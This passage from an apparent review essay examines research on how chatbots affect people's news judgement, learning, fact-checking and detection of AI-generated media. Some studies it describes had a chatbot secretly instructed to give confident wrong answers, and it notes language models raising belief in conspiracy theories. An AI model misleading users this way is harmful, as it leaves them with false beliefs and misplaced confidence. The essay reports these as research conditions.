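The first three rows describe much of what news literacy teachers want people to do. The zero for credibility is partly built into the tool, because a person reading one answer has no list of sources to choose from. But this is how offloading works, since the ChatGPT users had fewer occasions to think about credibility even though they hadn't decided it was unimportant. They did follow up slightly more often, which fits with follow-up questions being the most common use of chatbots for news.

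Mittal and colleagues put 40 people in each group of their experiment, but only 14 ChatGPT users and 21 Google users finished, and those who did may not be typical. The ChatGPT group averaged 11.6 points on the final knowledge test and the Google group 12.9, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The gaps were larger on two questions that required people to apply what they had learned. In the ChatGPT group, 57% correctly answered the one about reading a nutrition label, compared with 95% of the Google group. But the researchers found these two gaps by going through the test question by question, which makes a chance result more likely.

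Two older experiments had slightly different results. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) had 91 students research nanoparticles in sunscreen, a question much like the one about the sweetener. Students using ChatGPT 3.5 found the task less mentally demanding than those using Google, but they explored the question in less depth. *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?* (2024) compared chatbots, search engines and books with 92 participants, and found that passive learning depended more on the student's competence than on the tool.

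### When the answer is wrong

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, 1,372 participants worked on puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could use a chatbot if they wanted. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short, confident explanation.

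In the first study, people working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. With the chatbot available, they got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. People who opened the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it about 80% of the time. Having the chatbot also raised people's confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

The 80% figure includes some people who would have given the wrong answer without help, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that people tend to think of anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. When the chatbot's answer was faulty, Shaw and Nave also count following it as surrender (73% of cases across the three studies), and rejecting it and getting the puzzle right as proper offloading (20%). Someone who read the explanation carefully and was wrongly convinced by it therefore counts as having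 surrendered, even though that person was thinking.

Pay and immediate feedback can help people reject a chatbot's wrong answers. In the third study, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's faulty answers, compared with 20% among people without pay or feedback. Pay and feedback also raised accuracy without AI to 64%, but faulty answers from the chatbot still lowered it to about 46%.

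Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so it's unclear from their result which one helped. Two later sets of experiments separate them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested pay. They asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The questions were hard, and the AI model they used got them wrong almost every time.

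In the first of these experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. In a later one, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100. When people gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, those with AI asked it somewhat less often and got 17% right. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like a summary above search results. Without these payments, people who saw it answered "I don't know" only 1% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw no AI answer.

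This matters for news because "I don't know yet" is often the right response to a breaking story. The participants had no way of knowing that the AI's advice was usually wrong, and people who have found that chatbots usually get facts right have some reason to believe the next answer. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the effect can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. But the experiments do show that people gave up their doubts very easily, without any sign that the AI had information about the uniform.

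Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how feedback affects people's reliance on AI. Participants discussed questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the assistant that was always right 67% of the time and on the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

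People in these experiments could therefore learn to distrust a bad assistant, but not from the conversation alone. The questions were hard to check by reasoning. In a trial run, people with no assistant got 47% right when choosing between two answers, about what they would have got by guessing. People who know so little about a question have hardly anything to compare the AI's answer with.

### How good does the AI have to be?

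Wrong answers can do real damage and an AI can still be worth having, if it is right often enough. Shaw and Nave's numbers allow a rough calculation. If p is the share of puzzles on which the AI is right, having it available changes the average score by:

25p − 15(1 − p) percentage points

This is zero when p = 15 ÷ 40, or 37.5%. Above that, people score better on average with the AI than without it. The break-even point is low because more than half of the unaided answers were wrong, so a correct AI could fix more answers than a faulty one could spoil.

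The same calculation with unrounded figures, and for both groups in the third study, gives different break-even points.

| | Alone | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third study, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third study, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The better people do alone, the more reliable the AI has to be to help them. A keen news reader would need a better chatbot than someone who guesses from headlines. Current chatbots are probably reliable enough to help both on ordinary factual questions, given that the public broadcasters' audit found serious accuracy problems in only one answer in five. But Shaw and Nave made the AI wrong at random, whereas errors on news are concentrated in disputed or fast-changing stories, so a chatbot can do much worse on those than its average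 suggests. The figures also reflect having a chatbot available rather than using it every time, since participants in the first study opened it on only about 54% of the puzzles.

A higher score with AI does not show how skilled people are without it. The first study's figures imply that people using an AI that is right 85% of the time would score about 65% on average, compared with 46% alone. If a year of using the AI lowered their score alone to 40%, their score with it might hardly change, because that score depends mostly on the AI, and nobody would notice the loss until the AI was unavailable or wrong.

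In their second and third studies, Shaw and Nave took the AI away for one puzzle per person. Without time pressure or pay, participants got 47% and 42% of those puzzles right, close to the 46% for people who never had the chatbot. These results show no loss of skill, but seven puzzles are too few to expect one. Shaw and Nave cite stronger evidence from medicine, an observational study that linked doctors' repeated reliance on AI during colonoscopies to poorer results without it. Colonoscopies have little in common with reading the news, but the study shows that it is reasonable to worry about losing skill.

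### Three much-quoted studies

People discussing AI and thinking often cite three studies from 2025 that are weaker as evidence. In *AI Tools in Society*, Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and found a strong correlation (about −0.68) between using AI tools more and scoring lower on critical thinking. This may be because people who dislike effortful thinking use AI more. Younger participants also used AI more and scored lower, and they differ from older people in many other ways.

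Lee and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they used it. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those more confident in themselves reported more. The survey measured how much thinking people believed they had done, not how well they thought. Lee and colleagues noted that participants sometimes confused putting less effort into a task with thinking less critically about it. Checking a routine email less closely may also be sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues list this survey among research on deskilling, but it didn't test the same people's skills before and after they used AI.

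The third study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, did follow people over time. Its 54 participants wrote essays over several months with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool, while EEG sensors on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and many struggled to quote from essays they had just written. Less brain activity is what one would expect during an easier task, and people lose nothing when their brains work less hard with a calculator, but news coverage often presented the results as evidence of damage.

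The study's evidence on lost skill comes from a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without it and showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had written unaided from the start. Only 18 people took part in that session, split between two groups. Those who had always written unaided had also done the same task three times already, so they may have been better practised. In a comment on the study, Stankovic and colleagues raised concerns about its sample size, EEG analysis and inconsistent reporting of results. Marcoccia and colleagues are more careful than most of the headlines, saying only that the study suggests AI assistance alters the mental activity people bring to a task.

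### Where AI helps

Much research on education has found that AI helps people learn. *The calculator analogy* describes four meta-analyses from 2025 (studies that pool the results of many others), which all found generally positive effects on achievement and smaller positive effects on higher-order reasoning. It also notes that no study yet covers the long-term effects. In *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a review, personalised learning aids based on language models raised students' knowledge by about half a standard deviation across 12 trials with 955 students. The trials varied so much that a new one could plausibly find harm, and the review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low.

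These findings conflict less with Melumad and Yun's than they seem to, because the participants used AI summaries differently. In the studies that *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* reviews, people who saw AI summaries with a story or video did better on tests straight afterwards than people who had only the story or video. Melumad and Yun's participants had the summary instead of the original material.

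People may not be good at telling whether AI makes them think more or less. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates using ChatGPT reported much more mental engagement but did worse on a test than a group using traditional study methods. Surveys that ask people about this are therefore of limited use, whichever answer they give.

### From puzzles to news

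Shaw and Nave's experiments show how readily people accept a chatbot's answer, but not whether they would check a news story, because the participants had no other sources to look at. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle can redo the sum, whereas a reader who doubts the reported death toll of an earthquake has to check other sources. The film questions are closer to breaking news in this respect, because nobody could work out the colour of a uniform by reasoning.

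News readers also have opinions about politics and AI, while few people have strong feelings about a puzzle. Only one person in five trusts news from chatbots. Readers may therefore resist an AI's answer about an election more than its answer to a puzzle, including when the AI is right. They would then be less gullible than Shaw and Nave's participants, but no better at telling true from false.

The experiments on learning apply only partly to news. People who ignore the links beside a summary about gardening will probably ignore them beside a summary about a war. But Melumad and Yun gave both groups a topic to research, and most people don't research most news, so the measured losses apply best to people who used to open several reports.

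Feedback may be the most important difference. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study learned to distrust a bad assistant when they found out within minutes that it had misled them. A reader who believes a wrong summary about a sweetener will probably never find out, and may remember the chatbot as helpful. People could use AI for news for years without learning when to doubt it.

None of these experiments measured how well people judged news on their own before and after a period of using AI to help them judge it. A four-week study of people who checked headlines with AI came closer.

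## Does checking news with a chatbot weaken later judgement?

Checking a story with a good chatbot usually makes people's beliefs about that story more accurate. It is much less clear whether it also makes them worse at judging later stories on their own. A small MIT study found that people's unaided judgement declined over four weeks, but it had no comparison group. A larger experiment with a comparison group found no lasting harm or benefit.

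### Why conversations with AI change beliefs

The best evidence that chatbots can correct people comes from research on belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists thought a brief argument could rarely change. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a chatbot. Their belief fell much more than it usually does after a correction, and the effect lasted at least two months.

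To find out why, Costello, Pennycook and Rand removed one part of the conversation at a time in *Just the Facts* (2026). The 1,290 participants rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the AI.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard conversation) | 10.9 points |
| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 points |
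| Told the AI to keep its answers short | 13.8 points |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 points |

Only the version without facts was clearly weaker than the standard conversation, although the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about six points. In a second study with 903 people and a newer model, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, by 11.8 points after a single message written for that person, and by 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

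People might also have changed their minds because they saw the AI as neutral, but Costello and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which belief fell about as much when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Trust in AI made the conversations somewhat more effective, but they also worked on people who had little trust in it.

This is fairly good news for media literacy, since media literacy courses try to teach people to change their minds in response to relevant evidence. But in the 2026 experiments, the researchers mainly measured belief in the theory each person had discussed, not skill at judging new claims. Someone can learn why the flag on the moon seemed to wave without getting better at judging other news.

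### When the chatbot is wrong or unsure

A chatbot that changes minds with facts can also mislead people when its facts are wrong. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. It correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the 20 true ones. It labelled four true headlines false and gave uncertain answers about the other 13.

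Participants who had to read these checks were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who saw no checks. The gap between the shares of true and false headlines they believed was 4.5 percentage points smaller, which could be due to chance. They were about 13 points less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had labelled false, and 9 points more likely to believe false headlines when its answer was uncertain, perhaps because they took "it is possible" as a partial endorsement. Fact-checks written by people widened the gap by 18 points, mostly by raising belief in true headlines.

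ChatGPT 3.5 often hedged because it lacked information about recent events. Current chatbots can search the web, which removes much of that problem, but people still follow their wrong answers. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information…* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans checked political headlines with chatbots built on GPT-5.1. Their trust in true headlines rose and their trust in false ones fell, but trust also shifted when the chatbot gave a wrong or inconclusive answer.

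He and his colleagues had given each chatbot a political leaning by restricting it to left-leaning or right-leaning news sites and telling it to reflect that side's views. The slant made surprisingly little difference. A chatbot from the opposing side lowered readers' trust in false headlines as effectively as one from their own side. It was less effective only at raising trust in true headlines that were also politically distant from the reader.

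The same kind of conversation can also spread false beliefs. In a preliminary study by Costello and others, cited by He and colleagues, language models raised belief in conspiracy theories as effectively as they lowered it.

### Asking Grok

People on the social network X can request a fact-check of a post by tagging a chatbot in a reply, and the chatbot answers publicly. The news site Indicator reports that "is this true?" was the most common message to X's own chatbot, Grok, in the six months after X introduced this feature. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, counts about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025, though other versions of the paper give lower totals.

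People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when participants knew a check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently.

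Grok's accuracy is hard to establish. In one version of the paper, its verdicts agreed with those of human fact-checkers on 54.5% of a sample of 100 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 64%. In another version, with 188 posts, the figures were 57.9% and 59.3%. Since the professionals disagreed about roughly four posts in ten, many of the posts probably have no simple answer. Fast-moving events are even harder to check, and DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's problems during the fighting in June 2025.

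Users often ask chatbots about posts that turn out to be accurate. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) sampled requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. Perplexity agreed with most of Grok's verdicts in a sample the researchers checked, though both could be wrong about the same post. This fits Pfänder and Altay's finding that people err more by doubting true news than by believing false news.

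Grok can therefore correct people who doubt a true post. X's older system, Community Notes, lets volunteers write corrections that appear under misleading posts, but X doesn't display notes confirming that a post is true. *Asking Grok* (Bobek et al., 2026) also found that volunteers had written a note on only 4.9% of the 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about.

Grok's answers give users little to check for themselves. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link, while about 60% referred to unspecified reports or searches. None of these researchers tested whether regular Grok users became better or worse at judging posts without it.

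### The four-week study

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2026), Rani, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab tested people without AI several times over a month. They recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain, but 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67.

Participants judged whether pictures with news captions were real or fake. The real pictures came from news reports, such as a photograph of a crashed airliner's reassembled wreckage. The fake ones were AI-generated, including one of a supposed World Economic Forum gathering. The task therefore partly tested whether people could spot AI-generated pictures, which is a narrower skill than judging whether a news story is true.

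There were three sessions, at weeks 0, 2 and 4, each with the same three steps:

1. Participants judged four items on their own, two real and two fake.
2. They discussed each of those items with a chatbot for up to nine exchanges, then judged it again. The chatbot could search the web, and the researchers had instructed it to persuade people of the right answer.
3. They judged four new items without the chatbot.

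The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of about 21 percentage points on the items people discussed with it. People changed their answer in 81% of the conversations they began with a wrong one, and almost always kept an answer that was already right.

Unaided accuracy on the new items in step 3 fell by 15.3 points between week 0 and week 4, or about 0.6 fewer correct answers out of four. Accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed.

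Scores in step 1, before people had used the chatbot that day, changed less. They were slightly higher in week 2 than in week 0, but by week 4 they were 6.8 points lower than in week 0, or about a quarter of an item. That drop could be due to chance (p = .127).

People in step 3 accepted as many real items as before but more fakes. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity (d′) fell and they also became more inclined to believe items. A general drift towards believing, on its own, would have raised their scores on real items too, unless those scores were already close to perfect. Their ability to tell real news from fake therefore seems to have declined in step 3, but it is harder to establish whether AI caused the decline.

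### Did the AI cause the decline?

Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group that did the same tasks without AI. The 67 people might have judged the pictures in their third session just as badly, or even worse, if they had never used the chatbot.

Boredom is a plausible alternative explanation for the decline. Step 3 always came at the end of a 40-minute session, after dozens of messages to the chatbot, and in weeks 2 and 4 it included two extra items that people had seen before. Losing interest in the task would make week 4 worse than week 0, whereas tiredness alone wouldn't, because people were presumably tired in both weeks. A participant who stops looking for flaws will accept fake pictures and still get the real ones right, which is the pattern the researchers found.

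The items may also have differed in difficulty. The study used 49 in total, and each participant judged only two new fakes at the end of a session. If the fakes people saw in week 4 were harder, scores would have fallen without any loss of skill. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, warns that scores on different sets of items can't show an absolute loss of skill unless researchers first match the sets for difficulty. Trattner also says that the lack of a comparison group limits conclusions about what caused the decline.

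Rani and colleagues argue that the scores fell faster just after AI use (7.7 points every two weeks) than at the start of sessions (3.5 points), which would point to the AI or to fatigue. But each figure has a margin of error of about four points. If the two are treated as independent, the 4.2-point difference between them has a margin of about six points, so the results don't clearly show a faster decline after AI use.

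More than a third of the people recruited dropped out and are missing from the analysis. Dropout alone can't have produced the fall in scores, because the researchers compared the remaining participants with their own earlier scores, but the results describe only people willing to finish a month-long study. The paper also reports 1,512 ratings for each step, which is odd because 67 people judging four items in three sessions would give 804.

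The researchers had also removed six of their original 55 items because the AI misjudged them, so participants had almost no chance to catch the chatbot making a mistake. Phrases such as "you're right" became more common in participants' messages over the month, which Rani and colleagues treat as a possible sign of overreliance. But it is also sensible to agree more often with a chatbot that is nearly always right. People using a less accurate chatbot might have stayed more alert, or might have picked up false beliefs from it.

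### What the press reported

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* says that by week 4, unaided performance had fallen by 15 points "compared to before the study started". This is wrong because both scores in that comparison were measured after people had used the chatbot. Scores measured before they used it fell by 6.8 points, which may have been due to chance. MIT News also quotes a summary of *Fast Company*'s coverage that describes a 15% decline in people's ability to detect fake news without AI.

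MIT Media Lab's summary for the public, *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, is more careful. It says that performance immediately after using AI declined over time and that people's unaided judgement did not improve.

The paper concludes that AI assistance undermines long-term independent judgement, although its results section describes some recovery between sessions. Someone who judges pictures badly for a few minutes after using a chatbot, but does about as well as before two weeks later, has not lost a skill in the usual sense.

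MIT News also reports that about a quarter of participants felt they were improving while their performance declined. The paper gives the decline only as an average for all 67 people, so it doesn't show that this quarter got worse. The researchers sorted participants into five types based on their written comments, and MIT News repeats the finding that about a fifth were "Dependency Developers". These types are too loose to be strong evidence. For example, the paper uses largely the same quotations from one participant to illustrate both Dependency Developers and people who grew more sceptical of the AI.

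### A test with a comparison group

Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, compared people who used AI to check claims with people who did not. They randomly assigned 640 Americans to three groups. One group received an AI verdict with its sources, another examined evidence step by step with an AI tool, and a third read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited a fourth group of 321 people, who checked claims using any websites or tools they normally used.

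About ten days later, those who returned judged claims without the AI tool. Some of the claims were new to everyone.

| Group | Accuracy straight away | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later | Share who returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI verdict with sources | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% | 70.6% |
| Step-by-step AI tool | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% | 74.5% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% | 67.3% |
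| Own search | 73.2% | Not tested | 77.1% | 45.8% |

Both AI groups did very well at first but later forgot much of what they had learned about those claims. On new claims, they did about as well as people who had only read unrelated news. Using the AI had neither taught them to check claims nor made them noticeably worse at it.

The experiment can't rule out a small loss. The figures imply a margin of error of about eight points in each comparison with the news group, so AI users could really have been several points worse. They also used the tool in only one session, so we can't infer much about people who have asked a chatbot about the news every day for two years. Still, if a little AI use quickly damaged judgement, this experiment was more likely to show it than the MIT study was.

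The group that searched without AI did far better on new claims than the AI groups, and Churina and colleagues conclude that practising without AI may build a lasting skill. This is plausible because people tend to remember answers they have worked out better than answers they have read. But the researchers recruited this group separately, and fewer than half of its members came back. Those who did may have been unusually able or keen. Churina and colleagues calculate that the group would still be ahead of the AI groups after a worst-case adjustment for this.

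Another possible explanation is that some participants in this group also looked up the new claims ten days after the first session. The researchers had told them in that session to use any websites they liked, and did not record which ones they used. An advantage of about 16 points would be remarkable after a single session of practice.

Whether AI use harms people's judgement also depends on what they would otherwise have done. In Trattner's invented example, people get 70% of answers right after practice with AI, 70% after practice without it, and 60% after no practice. AI would have helped people who had never checked news and made no difference to those who had checked it themselves. If practice without AI had led to 80%, people who gave it up for a chatbot would have done worse as a result, even though the chatbot had taught them something. Researchers therefore need two comparison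 groups, one that practises without AI and one that doesn't practise, and Rani and colleagues had neither.

### Questions instead of answers

MIT News presents the study as showing that AI can be a coach or a crutch, depending on how it talks to people. This idea comes from an exploratory analysis in which Rani and colleagues had a language model label the chatbot's tactics in each conversation, then looked at how each tactic correlated with people's accuracy on fake items.

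One of the chatbot's tactics was to ask guiding questions, such as "What details can you verify?" This was associated with slightly lower accuracy while people were using the chatbot (r = −0.18) and higher accuracy on new items afterwards (r = 0.29). Correlations range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship, so both are modest. This pattern may be because questions slow people down but make them practise the reasoning, while ready answers spare them the effort.

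However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to a chatbot that asked questions. The chatbot was supposed to change the minds of people who were wrong and reinforce the answers of those who were right, so better judges had different conversations from the start. Guiding questions correlated most strongly with accuracy in step 1 (r = 0.46), before that day's conversations began. Rani and colleagues suggest that people may have learned from the questions over the weeks, but the same correlation would appear if the chatbot asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

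The correlations also rest on only about 48 cases, and guiding questions appeared in 40 of them, so only eight cases show what happened without such questions. The researchers tested many tactics at three points and mention no correction for running so many tests. The result for later accuracy only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .047), and with that many tests a few such results would turn up by chance.

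A trial that Trattner describes came closer to testing the idea properly. It randomly assigned 552 American adults to practise checking health claims in one of three ways. Some saw the AI's answer first, some had to look at evidence and judge the claim before seeing the answer, and some practised with sources but no AI. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims using evidence cards, without an answer from the AI.

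People who made their own judgement first did no better than those who saw the answer first, and may have done slightly worse. Their odds of being right were about 21% lower, but the plausible range ran from 38% lower to no difference. Looking at evidence before an answer differs from responding to guiding questions, so a chatbot that asks good questions could still teach people better.

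## Can people tell generated news from real, and do they now doubt both?

People are usually only a little better than chance at recognising AI-generated text, pictures and video. This matters less for judging news than it seems to, because whether AI made an item is a separate question from whether the item is true. Doubt may be the bigger problem, since people who know there are many fakes but can't recognise them may start rejecting genuine reports too. Experiments have produced some of this doubt, but in the largest of them it also led readers to return to a newspaper they trusted.

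### Made by AI, or untrue?

Readers can't judge whether a text is true just by knowing whether AI wrote it. Suppose an AI-written summary correctly explains that the researchers behind the sweetener headline studied mice, while a human columnist misreads the same research and warns that a morning coffee doubles the risk of stroke. A reader who could always identify AI-written text, and trusted only what people wrote, would reject the accurate summary and believe the false warning.

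The same mismatch occurs with video. Real footage of a flood becomes false news when someone posts it with the name of another country, and checking it for signs of AI won't reveal the deception. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler report an experiment with 802 people that compared a deepfake (a realistic AI-made or AI-altered recording), a crudely edited video and a genuine video in a false context. They point out that deepfakes dominate the discussion although other visual deception is more common.

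People nevertheless respond to a post's source. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), participants were more receptive to posts made by people than to AI-generated ones, even when the human posts were false. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in which deepfakes reduced support for a politician even among viewers who suspected the footage, and fact-checks did not undo all the harm.

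### How well people recognise AI

*As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found that people were right 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worst on text (52%) and images (53%), and somewhat better on video (57%) and audio (62%). The plausible range for the overall figure is 49% to 62%, which allows for a modest ability as well as none, so the title is slightly too strong. The search for papers ended in October 2024, so participants judged output from weaker generators than today's. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found almost the same accuracy, 56.1%, but this time the result was clearly above chance.

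Newer tests give very different answers, and they also used different material. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used deliberately difficult pictures. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) used faces that ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3 generated in July 2025. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) used short clips of films, historical scenes and nature. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used everyday scenes, such as people cooking, made with the video generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney.

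| Test | Participants | Material | Correct (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | 165 | Difficult images | 54% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | Silent video clips | 60% |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | Silent video clips | 62.5% |
| Kim and Kim | 1,664 | Portraits | 85% |

The choice of material probably explains much of the gap between 54% and 85%, as it does in headline experiments. Even within one test, the method of generation makes a large difference. In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, participants recognised 79% of the clips that AI had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it had made from a written description. Kim and Kim also recruited through social media and gave players a score and a title at the end, which may have attracted people who are good at the task. They say their result doesn't show that people have improved.

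*DF26* (2026) is a collection of 271 real and 2,420 generated videos of people giving speeches, official statements and studio interviews, which are closer to news than cats or portraits are. The generated videos came from seven recent video generators. Both people and detection software performed near chance at telling the real videos from the generated ones.

Two other figures sound worse than these but come from different tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study in which people mistook GPT-4o's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation, and another in which they mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. People don't converse with a news story when they read it, and hearing a voice as a particular person's is different from judging whether a recording is genuine. The report also notes that fakes combining video,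 sound and text seem easier to detect than text or sound alone, so people may do slightly better on their phones than in the tests with silent clips.

Participants in the study by Xue and colleagues accurately predicted that they would get 62% of the clips right. But they overestimated their rank among other people by about 13 places in 100, and those who were overconfident in their judgments of individual clips were more willing to share the clips. Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher were more overconfident on every measure. People's claims in surveys that they are good at spotting AI are therefore poor evidence of their actual ability.

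Some people will ask a chatbot whether something is AI-generated. Some new models judge this better than people do, but they can be heavily biased toward one answer. According to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified every AI portrait but also labeled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. A user who checked only suspicious pictures would see it catch every fake and might never learn that it often mislabels real photographs.

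### Do people now call everything fake?

People in these tests mostly showed no general tendency to doubt what they saw. Those who judged the portraits recognised 85.7% of the real ones and 84.7% of the AI ones, so they had almost no lean towards calling portraits real or AI. Their ability to tell the two apart (d′) fell with age, but no age group from the twenties to the sixties was noticeably more suspicious or more trusting than another. Participants watching everyday scenes had a d′ of 0.66 and also showed no overall lean, with a response bias (c) close to zero.

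When researchers find a bias in people's judgments, it is more often towards believing that content is real. Stockner and colleagues found that people were more accurate on real faces than on fake ones. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people recognised about 80% of real images, but 58% of AI images of everyday scenes and 40% of AI images of special scenes.

Sarfraz and colleagues conclude the opposite, that their viewers tended to assume AI was involved, but their averages don't support this. Viewers correctly identified 64% of real clips and an average of 57% across the three kinds of AI clip. They therefore labelled slightly fewer than half of all clips as AI, when half were. Nature footage was the only real footage they mistook for AI more often than not, judging it correctly 48% of the time.

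The suspicion people show in a test can also be a temporary reaction to being tested. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) analysed answers from 15,205 people, who called 63% of images fake at the start of the experiment. This bias towards answering "fake" shrank after only a few images. As with headline tests, a score that shows no bias towards "real" or "fake" doesn't measure how readily people believe what they see in a feed.

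### Local knowledge and false news about South Africa

Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, tested whether people could tell if news was true, rather than who or what made it, as in the tests above. They had 56 South Africans and 33 people from other countries rate ten true and ten AI-generated false articles about South Africa, from 1 ("definitely fake news") to 5 ("definitely true news"). They scored each group by how far its ratings were from 5 for true articles and 1 for false ones, as a percentage of the largest possible error.

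| | South Africans | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Error on true news | 40% | 52% |
| Error on false news | 62% | 55% |
| Average rating of true news | 3.41 | 2.92 |
| Average rating of false news | 3.49 | 3.19 |
| Discernment (true minus false) | −0.08 | −0.27 |

Average ratings calculated from the reported errors show that South Africans rated both true and false articles higher. Their ratings were therefore closer to 5 for the true articles and further from 1 for the false ones, which seems to explain why local readers look better at recognising true news and worse at recognising false news in the first two rows. Schlippe and colleagues also attribute the pattern to higher trust. Neither group could tell the two kinds of article apart, and both gave the false ones slightly higher ratings on average. South Africans did slightly less badly, but with 89 participants and 20 articles, that difference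 may well be due to chance.

Participants also ticked what had influenced each judgement. South Africans cited their own knowledge of the topic in 15.5% of correct judgements and the same share of wrong ones, so judgements that cited it were no more likely to be correct. People from other countries relied more on the quality of the writing, and cited it more often when they were wrong (26.9%) than when they were right (22.1%). Clumsy writing used to be a common warning sign of false news, but AI makes fluent writing easy to produce.

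Most participants were aged 18 to 24, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o, which generated all the false articles. All the true articles came from news outlets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an article's origin from the effect of whether it was true.

### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. It requires only that the public know fakes exist. In 2017, for example, Spain's foreign minister responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos.

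*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing true stories as misinformation, in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about a real incident (or watched it, in two of the experiments) in which one of four former politicians said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a statement, invented for the study, that dismissed the story as misinformation, either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true or by blaming political opponents.

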